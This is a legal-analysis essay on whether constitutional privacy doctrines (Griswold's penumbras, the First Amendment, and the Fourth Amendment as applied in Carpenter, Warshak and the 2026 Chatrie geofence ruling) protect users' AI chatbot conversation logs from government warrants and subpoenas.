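The First Amendment has the clearest counterpart in AI conversations. In *Griswold*, Douglas included "freedom of inquiry, freedom of thought" among the rights it protects, and noted that the right of association also covers groups formed for social, legal or economic benefit. A person using a chatbot to make a decision is inquiring and thinking, and the log records both, along with what the person read. AEI, a think tank, argues that a chatbot's output is speech for the same reason the Supreme Court gave for video games. If that is right, demanding a log is like demanding someone's library record and private notes together.

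The Fourth Amendment protects "papers," and a long conversation with an AI about a marriage is at least as private as most papers in a desk drawer. Whether that protection still applies when a company holds the text is a separate dispute.

The other three amendments add less to the argument. The Fifth forbids the government to compel testimony, but nobody compelled the user to type. *Boyd* extended the protection to private papers, but the Court has since largely abandoned that view. To use the Third, an advocate would have to compare government-directed monitoring software to a soldier living in the house, which is a weak analogy. The Ninth confirms only that the Constitution's list of rights is incomplete.

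Douglas did not claim that Connecticut had breached each amendment separately, so an advocate does not need to show that all five fit intimate AI conversations well. But when only two do, one can reasonably ask why a court should not simply apply those two.

### Intellectual privacy and intimate privacy

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, gives the fullest account of why the First Amendment might protect records. His *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) defines the term as "the protection of records of our intellectual activities." The theory starts with freedom of thought and extends to private spaces, the right to read and the confidentiality of communications. Its structure resembles Douglas's penumbra, but Richards explains more clearly how the written right connects to the unwritten ones. He argues that people need to develop ideas in private if they are to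 have anything interesting to say in public.

*The Dangers of Surveillance* (Richards, 2013) divides the theory into a normative claim and an empirical one. The normative claim is that people should be free to reach their own conclusions on any subject, however trivial, which requires protecting thinking, reading and "private consultation with confidantes." Whether a chatbot counts as a confidante is doubtful, but someone using one to decide whether to have a child is plainly thinking and reading. The empirical claim is that surveillance deters people from thoughts and actions that others might consider deviant.

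The extension argument also needs a link between decisional privacy, which *Griswold* protected, and informational privacy, which a demand for records threatens. Richards (2006), in *The Information Privacy Law Project*, argued that the two have so many historical, doctrinal and theoretical connections that they are "ultimately analytically indistinct." But the essay also recommends that lawyers think about databases in terms of confidentiality or data protection, because Richards considers privacy a slippery and limiting concept.

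Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, focuses on intimate life rather than intellectual life. In *Sexual Privacy* (2018), she defined sexual privacy as the "identity-enabling and equality-protecting rules and norms" that govern access to, and information about, people's bodies, intimate activities, and gender and sexual identities. She calls it a cornerstone for sexual autonomy and consent, so on this view the freedom to make intimate choices includes control over intimate information.

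Citron later adopted the broader term "intimate privacy." In a CyberScoop interview, *In her new book, Danielle Keats Citron makes the case*, she says it covers people's health, closest relationships and innermost thoughts, which they record all day by browsing, searching and texting. Citron's *A New Compact for Sexual Privacy* (2021) describes companies tracking periods, abortions and sexual fantasies. A chatbot can collect all of this in one place, in the user's own words.

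Citron's proposals, however, are mostly for legislatures. They include federal and state penalties for invasions of sexual privacy and less legal immunity for some online platforms. They support the view that intimate information deserves special protection, but not the claim that *Griswold* already provides it.

Richards and Citron also disagree about how to limit surveillance. In *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards, Citron and David Gray called intellectual privacy "too narrow and politically fraught" as an organizing principle. They preferred to limit technologies capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance.

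The two theories protect overlapping but different material in chat logs. Richards's theory covers a user working out an opinion on religion or taxes, while Citron's covers a daily list of symptoms that contains hardly any ideas. The subject matter of *Griswold* is closer to that of Citron's theory, but an advocate needs Richards's First Amendment reasoning to explain why the right should cover records.

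### Whether fear of exposure works like a ban

The fourth premise rests on *NAACP v. Alabama*, in which the Court treated a demand for members' names as a likely restraint on association even though Alabama had not banned anyone from associating.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Carey*. It let the mail-order company assert its customers' rights partly because customers might not sue for themselves, for fear of the publicity. An advocate would argue that the same fear affects people asking for advice. Someone who expects investigators to read a question about contraception may not ask it, and may then make a different or less informed choice.

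Courts have been skeptical of this reasoning when the people suing could not point to a specific injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people the Army had watched for their political activities argued that the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough. Richards also describes a 2007 appeals court ruling that plaintiffs could not challenge the National Security Agency's secret wiretapping program because they could not prove it had targeted them.

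These cases are a serious obstacle for users who merely worry that someone might read their chats. They are a smaller obstacle for a user whose conversations prosecutors have already obtained, or for a provider served with a warrant, because either can point to a specific demand.

#### Evidence of deterrence

Richards supports the empirical claim with literature, including Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. Richards also cites social science, including studies of self-censorship in communist states and a study of a European Union rule that required companies to retain communications data. The European study concluded that people under pervasive surveillance tend to make choices that "conform to mainstream expectations." This evidence is relevant, but it comes from other settings and cannot show how many people would stop asking a chatbot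 about an affair or an infection.

Citron's (2019) evidence about intimate life is closer in subject, but it concerns private abusers rather than police with a warrant. In *Why Sexual Privacy Matters for Trust*, she found that people avoid dating after someone has posted their nude photos or secretly recorded them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a reasonable but unmeasured prediction that chatbot users "would be chilled" without privacy protections, and gives a prompt about getting abortion pills as an example.

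The popularity of chatbots is some evidence against a large effect. Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, had about 20 million monthly users in February 2026, despite widespread concern about privacy on such platforms. But total use could rise even while people avoided particular subjects. A useful study would compare users who know the government can obtain their chats with similar users who believe it cannot, with separate results for intimate topics.

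Judge Richard Posner, whom Richards quotes, raised a different objection in 2005, arguing that machine processing cannot in itself invade privacy because a computer is not sentient and its sifting keeps most data from human eyes. Much safety monitoring works this way. The reply is that deterrence depends on what users expect to happen after software processes their conversations. If the software flags a conversation, an employee may read it and the company may call the police, so users have reason to be careful.

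### A chatbot is neither a spouse nor a physician

Douglas described marriage as "intimate to the degree of being sacred" and "a bilateral loyalty, not commercial or social projects." A chatbot account is a commercial arrangement, and the software has no loyalty to the user. Huntington, a legal scholar quoted in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, says that people who feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot are "actually in a relationship with a tech company." Huntington adds that the law does not treat AI companions as therapists, so users get the feeling of therapy without its safeguards.

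The comparison with a physician is also weak. Doctors have professional duties of confidentiality, but *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* finds "nothing resembling professional secrecy" governing consumer chatbots. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) describes a debate over whether to regulate companion chatbots as consumer products, online platforms, medical tools or something like relationships. A court is unlikely to give constitutional protection to a relationship that the law has not yet classified.

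An advocate can avoid most of this difficulty by dropping the claim that the user and the chatbot form a protected relationship. The supplier in *Carey* was a mail-order company, and Baird was a lecturer who gave away a package of contraceptive foam. Neither was a spouse or physician. The Court protected the individual's decision about contraception, and the supplier was a means of carrying it out. A chatbot could be a means of making such a decision.

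This version is better, but it covers much less. *Carey* protects decisions about contraception and childbearing. A conversation about depression, a sexual fantasy or a failing marriage may be just as intimate, but the user would need some other authority to protect it. A broader argument has to rely more on Citron and Richards and less on what the Court has held.

### Logs that are mostly not intimate

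Many people use chatbots for intimate purposes. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* says that hundreds of millions of people confide things like health symptoms and emotional distress to them. *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that people use general-purpose chatbots as therapists, medical advisers and confidants. It adds that products such as ChatGPT Health encourage people to share more.

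The share of chatbot use that is intimate is harder to establish. Greene-Sanders (2026), in *AI Chatbots as Companions*, a Congressional Research Service report, cautions that much of what is known about these interactions comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Figures for general use are firmer but less relevant. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) cites a finding that 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, use AI to find information, but that category includes both intimate questions, such as one about herpes, and routine ones, such as one about train times.

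A court could respond to this mixture by protecting the entire log, since the intimate passages are scattered through it. But that would extend a right about intimate decisions to spreadsheets and homework, which *Griswold* does not support. If the court protected only the intimate passages, someone would have to read the log to find them, and that reading would already expose the user. A judge could reduce the harm by assigning the sorting to someone outside the investigation, or by limiting the demand to particular dates and subjects before the provider hands anything over.

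Even for intimate passages, the right would not be absolute. Under *Carey*, a compelling interest can justify a narrowly drawn burden on the right, and investigating a violent crime would often qualify. A warrant for the messages in which a user planned to attack a former partner would probably be upheld, however intimate they were. A demand for the same user's entire history would be easier to challenge, because most of it would have nothing to do with the attack.

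The argument is strongest against a reverse warrant that targets a protected choice. Suppose a state ordered a provider to name everyone who had asked how to get emergency contraception. The state would be demanding a list of names, as in *NAACP*, and the list would concern a decision that *Griswold*, *Eisenstadt* and *Carey* protect. The demand would probably discourage other people from asking, and the state would struggle to identify a compelling reason for it. Few real demands look like this. In most of the known American cases, investigators wanted intimate or personal chats as evidence of some other crime.

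## The argument that Griswold protects choices and not records

The opposing view is that *Griswold* protects intimate choices and does not limit who may read a record of them. The case for this view comes from Supreme Court decisions on other subjects and consists of four arguments:

- *Griswold* and its successors struck down bans, and a warrant is not a ban.
- Complaints about searches belong to the Fourth Amendment.
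- Courts now accept an unwritten right only if history supports it.
- Inferring rights from penumbras has no clear limit.

### A warrant forbids nothing

The contraception laws of Connecticut, Massachusetts and New York each kept people from doing something they wanted to do, but a warrant for a chat log does not. Someone who asked a chatbot about emergency contraception can still buy it after the police have read the conversation, and faces no penalty for having asked.

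*Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) is useful to skeptics because police entered a bedroom, but the Supreme Court ruled only on Texas's ban on same-sex intimacy. Officers answering a report of a weapons disturbance went into John Lawrence's apartment near Houston and said they found him having sex with another man. Texas convicted both men under the ban, and the Court struck it down. The Court observed that nobody seemed to have questioned the officers' right to enter.

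Skeptics can also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which overruled *Roe v. Wade*. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion criticized *Roe* for confusing "the right to shield information from disclosure" with the right to make important personal decisions without government interference. Alito put *Griswold* and *Eisenstadt* among the cases about decisions, which is the best single piece of evidence for the skeptics' reading. But he was explaining why cases about information could not support a right to abortion, and he did not decide what those cases protect.

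*Griswold* does not fit neatly into Alito's classification. The U.S. Supreme Court cited six earlier disputes over "penumbral rights of 'privacy and repose,'" and only one of them, about sterilizing convicts, concerned a reproductive choice. The others included a police raid on a family's home, a warrantless health inspection and a jail conversation that officials secretly recorded. Justice Douglas evidently thought that intrusions and bans threatened the same right. But these citations are weak authority, because the government won both the inspection case and the jail case.

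A better reply is that the Court in *Griswold* objected partly to enforcement by police searching bedrooms. When the state is trying to suppress a protected choice, the search is part of the suppression, and under *Carey* a burden on the choice can be enough. This reply is persuasive when a demand targets people who asked about contraception. It is much less so when a fraud investigation happens to turn up the same conversation, because the police are then not enforcing a rule about contraception. The skeptics are right about demands of this second kind, which are the usual ones.

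### Claims about searches belong to the Fourth Amendment

FBI agents attached a recording device to a public telephone booth and overheard Charles Katz passing on betting information. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Katz, and its test for what counts as a search still governs. But Justice Stewart, writing for the Court, also warned that the Fourth Amendment "cannot be translated into a general constitutional 'right to privacy.'" He had dissented in *Griswold* two and a half years earlier, and he supported the point by quoting Justice Black's dissent in that case.

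Stewart acknowledged that other parts of the Constitution protect privacy. He named the First, Third and Fifth Amendments and cited *NAACP v. Alabama*, nearly the same sources Douglas had used, but he did not combine them into a zone of privacy. He wrote that almost everything the government does interferes with someone's privacy to some degree, so the question in each case is whether the interference violates a command of the Constitution. He left a person's general right to be let alone largely to state law.

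*Katz* is consistent with *Griswold* because Stewart was describing the limits of only the Fourth Amendment. But it suggests that a user who objects to a search should identify the provision that forbids it, and later cases made this a rule.

#### The rule that the specific amendment governs

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a diabetic man sued police officers who had injured him during a stop. The Supreme Court held that courts must judge such claims by the Fourth Amendment's standard of reasonableness, not by substantive due process. Five years later, in *Albright v. Oliver*, an Illinois man claimed that the authorities had prosecuted him without probable cause. A four-justice plurality of the Court applied *Graham*'s rule that where an amendment is "an explicit textual source of constitutional protection" against a kind of government behavior, that amendment must guide the analysis.

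Lower courts soon applied the rule expansively in First, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth Amendment cases, as Massaro (1998) noted in *Reviving Hugo Black*. Massaro argued that the rule might also have a pervasive effect on substantive due process. A federal appeals court even applied it to claims that the government had taken private property, a reading Massaro conceded was entirely plausible.

The rule matters for chat logs because the two standards are so different. Under the Fourth Amendment, a valid warrant based on probable cause is usually enough to allow a search, however intimate the material. Under *Griswold* and *Carey*, the government would also need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn demand. Under *Graham*, a user cannot obtain this stricter standard merely by describing a complaint about a search as a complaint about intimate liberty.

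#### A gap in the rule

A gap in the rule appeared in the U.S. Supreme Court case *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998). A California sheriff's deputy chased a motorcycle through a residential neighborhood at up to 100 miles an hour. When the motorcycle tipped over, the patrol car struck and killed Philip Lewis, the motorcycle's 16-year-old passenger. Some groups supporting the county argued that the Fourth Amendment governed his parents' claim and ruled out substantive due process.

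The Court disagreed, explaining that *Graham* applies only if the specific amendment "covers" the claim. The Fourth Amendment covers searches and seizures, and the chase was neither, because the deputy had not stopped Lewis by means intended to stop him. The due process claim was therefore available.

This causes a problem for skeptics who also think that users lose Fourth Amendment protection by sharing their conversations with a company. If obtaining a log from the provider is not a search, then under the reasoning in *Lewis* the Fourth Amendment does not cover the claim, and *Graham* no longer blocks a claim based on *Griswold*. Skeptics could answer with the looser wording in *Albright*, under which the question is whether an amendment addresses a "particular sort of government behavior." On that reading, the Fourth Amendment governs all evidence gathering, including the kinds it permits.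 But *Lewis* is the stronger authority because it came later and had a majority.

Even so, the user would gain little. The parents in *Lewis* lost because an officer's conduct violates substantive due process only if it "shocks the conscience." The Court's example was the forced pumping of a suspect's stomach. A subpoena that complies with the Stored Communications Act is far less extreme. The user would have a somewhat better chance against a statute ordering providers to monitor intimate conversations, because courts judge legislation by a different test.

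*Graham* also does not bar First Amendment claims, because it requires courts to prefer specific guarantees to general ones, and freedom of speech is a specific guarantee. A provider that relied on *NAACP v. Alabama* to resist a demand for users' names would not be claiming an unwritten liberty under the Due Process Clause, so the rule would not bar its claim, but the provider would not need *Griswold* to make that claim either.

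### The history test

The U.S. Supreme Court has since moved *Griswold*'s right from penumbras to the Due Process Clause, which Justice Douglas had avoided relying on. *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997) lists marital privacy and the use of contraception among the liberties that the clause protects, citing *Griswold*. The move gave the right a firmer basis in the Constitution's text, but it also made any extension subject to the test for new due process rights.

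In *Glucksberg*, a case about Washington State's ban on assisting suicide, the Court set two requirements for a claimed right. The right must be "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition" and essential to ordered liberty, and the person claiming it must give a "careful description" of it. If the right qualifies, a law that infringes it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Otherwise, the law need only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest, as nearly every law is.

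The outcome in that case depended largely on how the Supreme Court described the right. The doctors and patients who challenged the ban claimed a "liberty to choose how to die," and the appeals court had asked whether there was a right to die. The Supreme Court rephrased the claim as a right to commit suicide with someone else's help. It then found that more than 700 years of English and American law had almost always condemned the practice.

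In 1990, the Court assumed that a patient may refuse lifesaving food and water. It later explained in *Glucksberg* that this right came from the old common-law rule that forcing medicine on someone is battery, not from an abstract idea of autonomy. So a new claim can succeed if an old legal rule supports it.

The *Glucksberg* majority also refused to adopt Justice Harlan's method from *Poe v. Ullman*, which Justice David Souter favored. The user therefore cannot count on the version of *Griswold*'s reasoning that best suits a conversation stored on a company's server.

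*Dobbs* made the test stricter. Alito wrote that historical inquiry is "essential" whenever someone asks the Court to recognize a new part of liberty. He also rejected appeals to a broad right of autonomy, which he said could also protect illegal drug use and prostitution.

#### Describing a right to private AI conversations

If a user claims a right to keep AI conversations from the government, success depends almost entirely on how the court words the claim.

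| The right, from narrow to broad | What history offers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| To keep AI conversations from the government | Nothing, because the technology is too new | Fails |
| To keep advice on intimate matters from the government | An old privilege for clients of lawyers, but none at common law for patients of doctors | Probably fails |
| To keep private papers from the government | English and American law going back to 1765 | Passes, but the Fourth Amendment already covers it |
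| To control all information about oneself | No tradition this broad | Fails |

The narrowest wording of the right decides the case without any historical research, because nobody in 1868, when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, had a view about chatbots. The Court in *Glucksberg* also quoted an earlier statement that the "mere novelty" of a claim is reason enough to doubt it. This seems unfair to claims about new technology, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh partly agreed in his *Dobbs* concurrence. He wrote that constitutional rights apply to situations nobody foresaw, but his examples, the First Amendment's application to the internet and the Fourth Amendment's to cars, both involve rights written in the Constitution.

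A claimed right to confidential advice comes closest to what people use chatbots for and matches the facts of *Griswold*, but it has weak historical support. English judges refused to recognize a doctor-patient privilege in 1776, and American states began to create one by statute only in 1828. If the common law let a court compel a surgeon to repeat a patient's secrets, it is hard to find a deeply rooted right to keep a chatbot's records secret.

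Legal protection for private papers has a much stronger history. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), an English court condemned the king's messengers for breaking into a writer's house and seizing his papers. A footnote in *Griswold* quotes *Boyd*'s long praise of that judgment. But *Entick* is also one of the main sources of the Fourth Amendment. A user who relies on it is therefore making a search claim, and *Graham* requires courts to analyze that claim under the Fourth Amendment.

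The broadest wording, a right to control all information about oneself, faces the objection from *Dobbs* that it lacks support in history. Such a right would cover tax returns, census forms and business accounts, which governments have long demanded. The user therefore has no claim that both has enough history behind it and protects more than the Fourth Amendment already does.

A reasonable reply is that the Court has not always insisted on narrow wording. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which recognized a right of same-sex couples to marry, the justices asked about marriage in general. They noted that the Court had not asked whether there was a right to interracial marriage when it struck down bans on it in 1967. *Dobbs* left *Obergefell* in place, so the choice of wording is still partly open. But the justices who joined *Dobbs* would probably not choose broad wording to create a new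 right.

### Griswold's present standing

*Griswold* is still good law. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Dobbs* that nothing in the opinion should "cast doubt on precedents that do not concern abortion," mainly because abortion, unlike contraception, destroys potential life. A footnote also distinguishes them on historical grounds, since by the late 1950s at least 46 states prohibited abortion except to save the mother's life, whereas Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives was "an extreme outlier" in 1965. Kavanaugh wrote separately that overruling *Roe* does not threaten *Griswold* or *Eisenstadt*.

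The three dissenters were not reassured and replied that the majority could have written just as long an opinion showing that American law had offered no support for a right to contraceptives until the middle of the twentieth century. Whether history supports even the original right depends on how the Court describes it. The dissenters' point is fair if the right is a right to obtain contraceptives, but history favors *Griswold* if the question is whether states traditionally punished couples for using them.

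Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority opinion and agreed that it did not affect *Griswold*. In a concurrence that no other justice joined, he urged the Court to reconsider "all of this Court's substantive due process precedents, including *Griswold*" in future cases. Thomas thinks the Due Process Clause guarantees only procedure, so any decision that finds unwritten liberties in it is wrong. He suggested that the Court had reclassified *Griswold* because the justices recognized the "facial absurdity" of its penumbral argument. After overruling these cases, he would ask whether the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of citizens' "privileges or immunities" secures any of the same rights.

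The Court has not taken up Thomas's proposal. In November 2025, it declined to hear an appeal in which Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk, asked it to overrule *Obergefell*. No justice publicly dissented, but a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. In March 2026, the Court enforced an unwritten right in an emergency order in *Mirabelli v. Bonta*. It sided with California parents who objected to school policies that could keep a child's gender transition from them, relying partly on parents' due process rights recognized in *Meyer* and *Pierce*.

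These actions suggest that the present Court will protect unwritten rights it considers old and established, including some it first recognized a century ago, but they are not evidence that it will recognize new ones. A state that banned contraceptives today would very probably lose under *Griswold*. A user who cited *Griswold* against a warrant for a chat log, however, would be asking for a new protection.

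### Whether penumbral reasoning has a limit

Black warned in his *Griswold* dissent that judges could stretch or shrink a word like "privacy" as they pleased. AI chat logs illustrate the stretching. If the zone of privacy covers an intimate conversation with a chatbot, it may also cover a search history, a record of pharmacy purchases or a log of visits to a clinic, since each can reveal the same facts. *Griswold* contains no rule for distinguishing them, so judges would have to rely on their own sense of what is intimate.

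The legal scholar Robert Pushaw called penumbral reasoning "transparently fictional." Alex Kozinski, then a federal appeals judge, and the law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in *A Penumbra Too Far* (1993) that it "cuts both ways," because judges can use it to infer government powers as well as individual rights. Richard Levy argued that similar reasoning could justify judicial protection of economic interests, which Douglas was trying to avoid when he refused to follow *Lochner*.

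The main defense of penumbral reasoning comes from the law professors Glenn Reynolds and Brannon Denning. Their *Comfortably Penumbral* (1997) describes the method as drawing logical inferences from the relevant parts of the Constitution and how they relate to one another. They consider *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the classic example. The Constitution does not mention a national bank, but the Court inferred from its structure that Congress could create one and that states could not tax it. Reynolds had argued earlier, in *Penumbral Reasoning on the Right* (1992), that conservative judges reason this way too.

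*Printz v. United States* (1997) supports Reynolds. The Court held that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on gun buyers. Justice Antonin Scalia, a determined critic of unwritten rights, wrote the opinion. He acknowledged that no constitutional text addressed the precise question, and he relied on history, precedent and the Constitution's structure.

Reynolds and Denning show that inferring unwritten rules is a normal part of constitutional law, so a court could not reject a claim about chat logs merely because the claim relies on that method. They do not establish where the zone of privacy ends. *McCulloch* and *Printz* concern the division of power between the federal government and the states, which the Constitution sets out in some detail. A right of privacy inferred from the shared purpose of several amendments has much less text to define its limits.

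An advocate could narrow the claim to protections that a written right would fail without, as in *NAACP v. Alabama*. With evidence that disclosure deters people from exercising that right, this narrower claim could still defeat a demand for the names of everyone who asked about contraception. It would not protect a conversation merely because it was intimate.

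## The argument that the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs without Griswold

The Fourth Amendment protects "papers," and if taking a chat log is a search, the government ordinarily needs a warrant whatever the log contains. A user who relies on the amendment therefore does not have to establish an unwritten right or show that a conversation was intimate. The dispute is over whether the government searches anything of the user's when it gets the log from a company. The best authority is *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about phone location records, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026. Much of the reasoning applies to chatbots, although none of the opinions mentions them.

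### What counts as a search

Courts once asked mainly whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. They later adopted a second test from Justice Harlan's concurrence in *Katz*, the 1967 telephone booth case. Under that test, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy, which means that the person actually expected privacy and society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

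Most chatbot users easily satisfy the first half of the test, since they write from personal accounts and do not publish their chats. The second half is harder because of the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person keeps no Fourth Amendment privacy in information voluntarily given to someone else. The doctrine comes from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in canceled checks and deposit slips held by his bank, because by revealing his affairs to the bank he took the risk that it would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dialed on a landline.

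A broad reading of these cases would leave chat logs unprotected, because users know that the company receives what they type. But the telephone company in *Smith v. Maryland* also carried its customers' conversations, which *Katz* protects. So passing words through a company's equipment does not by itself end their protection.

### Email and cell phone records

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended this protection to email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). As Suarez and Mieczkowski explain, the court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider. It therefore required the government to get a warrant for their content and held the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent it allows access without one.

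Users write prompts and entrust them to a provider, as they do with emails, so Suarez and Mieczkowski think *Warshak* supports a claim about chat logs better than any case about location does. But the ruling binds only courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Chatbot providers also answer users' messages, while email providers usually just carry messages between people. The court also suggested that the result might change if a provider monitored messages closely enough.

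The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's cell-site records, which show the towers a phone has connected to, from wireless carriers. They used a court order under the Stored Communications Act, not a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of these records was a search. It declined to apply *Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland* partly because the records were far more revealing than checks or dialed numbers, since people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices. The Court also reasoned that customers did not truly share the records, because a phone is practically necessary in modern life and creates them automatically.

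The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland* in place. Perkins Coie notes that lower courts then struggled to apply the new limit to other technologies. *Chatrie* was the Court's first attempt to clarify that limit.

### Chatrie v. United States

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security footage showed him apparently talking on a cell phone beforehand, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, a reverse warrant for a company's records of which phones were in a particular area at a particular time.

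The warrant directed Google to search Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, usually to within 20 meters. The search had three steps:

1. Google produced anonymous data on the phones within 150 meters of the credit union during a one-hour period. There were 19 users.
2. Officers chose nine of them, and Google showed where those phones had gone over two hours, including outside the circle.
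3. Officers chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge thought the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Chatrie then pleaded guilty and appealed, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*. A panel of the Fourth Circuit ruled that there had been no search. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on that question.

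The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, and Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined it. Her reasoning had five votes, so it binds lower courts. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but for a different reason. Justices Alito, Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

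#### How revealing the records were

The first of the two main questions Kagan took from *Carpenter* was how much the records revealed. Location History was more precise than the cell-site records in *Carpenter*, which had placed the suspect within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. It commonly logged 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. Police could also use it to trace past movements without having decided in advance whom to follow.

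The government replied that two hours of data was too little to matter. Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. Her more fundamental point was that the Fourth Amendment sets no minimum amount of information for a search. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still conducted a search, and in *Katz* the police had recorded just 18 minutes of calls. Whether a search occurred also cannot depend on what officers find, because they cannot know that when they begin.

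#### Whether Chatrie had truly shared them

The second question was whether Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. The government emphasized that Location History was optional and that only about a third of account holders had turned it on. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompts did not explain how often Google would record a user's location, or that the government might obtain the data.

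Kagan's broader answer is more important for chatbots. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, such as sending an email, uploading a photo or adding a calendar entry, involves choosing to use some service. If each choice counted as sharing information with the company, protection would depend on which features were popular enough to be unavoidable. The government had suggested that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders used Location History. Kagan thought such a test unworkable and concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

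#### The personal journal

Kagan also relied on how people used Location History, a factor missing from *Carpenter* because most people never see their cell-site records. Google's users consulted it to remember a restaurant or retrace a trip, and they could edit it. She wrote that it served as "a personal journal" and compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

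This comparison is the closest the Supreme Court has come to endorsing *Warshak*. It is dicta, because no one in *Chatrie* had asked for an email, but five justices treated the privacy of stored email as the easy case and reasoned from it to location.

#### What the Court left undecided

The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit without deciding whether the warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit must determine whether each step had probable cause and a sufficiently particular description of what the police could take. It may also reconsider whether the evidence can be used under the good-faith exception.

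Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. The warrant let officers choose whose movements to examine and whose names to learn without returning to the magistrate. They first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The same objection would apply to a warrant that let investigators collect anonymous prompts and then decide for themselves which authors to identify.

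*Chatrie* is back before the Fourth Circuit, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Practice Advisory, Chatrie v. United States*. The Fourth Circuit appears not to have ruled on remand as of early December 2026. On June 30, the Supreme Court also told the Eleventh Circuit and Texas's highest criminal court to reconsider geofence decisions, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

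### A chat log under each opinion

Chat logs have a strong claim to protection under Kagan's first question. Location data may show that someone went to a clinic, but police have to guess why, whereas the person's prompts often include the reason. Chat logs also let investigators look back over months or years. The Fourth Amendment sets no minimum amount of information for a search, so a demand for one conversation is as much a search as a demand for all of them. A log that the user rereads and continues resembles a personal journal at least as much as a map of past trips does.

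The formal holding in *Chatrie* covers only cell phone location, and Kagan relied heavily on how central phones are to daily life. Many people live without chatbots, and others use them only on a work computer. But after *Chatrie*, the government will find it hard to argue that users have no privacy in a service unless it is indispensable.

#### Words typed to the company's own system

The government's strongest ground for distinguishing chat logs from location data and email is that a chatbot user deliberately writes to the provider's own system. Location History ran in the background, and an email provider delivers messages to someone else. Kagan said that Chatrie had not shared his location in the "normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it," but a chatbot user wants the provider's software to read the prompt and reply. On this view, the provider resembles the bank in *Miller*,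 which took part in its customer's transactions.

This is a serious argument, because none of Kagan's examples involves a company that answers the user. But several involve deliberate acts, such as writing a document or uploading a photo, so the choice to type cannot be decisive. Google also processed Location History to give users traffic updates and recommendations they presumably wanted. And wanting software to process a question about a miscarriage does not mean wanting the company's employees to read it, much less the police. *Chatrie* is better read as covering chat logs, though a lower court could reject that reading without defying the Supreme Court.

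#### Gorsuch's property test

Gorsuch would abandon both *Katz* and the third-party doctrine. He objected that judges cannot reliably determine which expectations of privacy are reasonable, and he doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists or doctors. He would ask whether the government searched the person's "papers" or "effects." In the founding era, "effects" covered most kinds of personal property.

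He examined the user's rights over Location History and decided that it was one of Chatrie's effects. The same questions about a user's rights apply to a chatbot's terms.

| What Gorsuch considered | Location History | The question for a chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the contract | Google called it "your" information | Do the terms call conversations the user's content? |
| Editing | The user could review and change it | Can the user revise prompts and remove saved memories? |
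| Export and deletion | The user could do either at will | Are both available, and does deletion remove the provider's copy? |
| Keeping others out | Google promised to prevent unauthorized access and disclosure | Do the terms promise the same? |
| State law | Virginia defines computer data as property | Does the user's state do so? |

A provider that lets users export and delete their conversations, and describes them as the users' own, would satisfy most of this test. The provider's right to use the data for some purposes would not defeat the users' claim. Gorsuch noted that people still own the car keys they give a valet and the dog they leave with a neighbor. But deletion may be less complete than it appears. Suarez and Mieczkowski describe a copyright suit by *The New York Times* in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. The chats are probably still the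 users' property despite the order, since courts can order people to preserve things they own.

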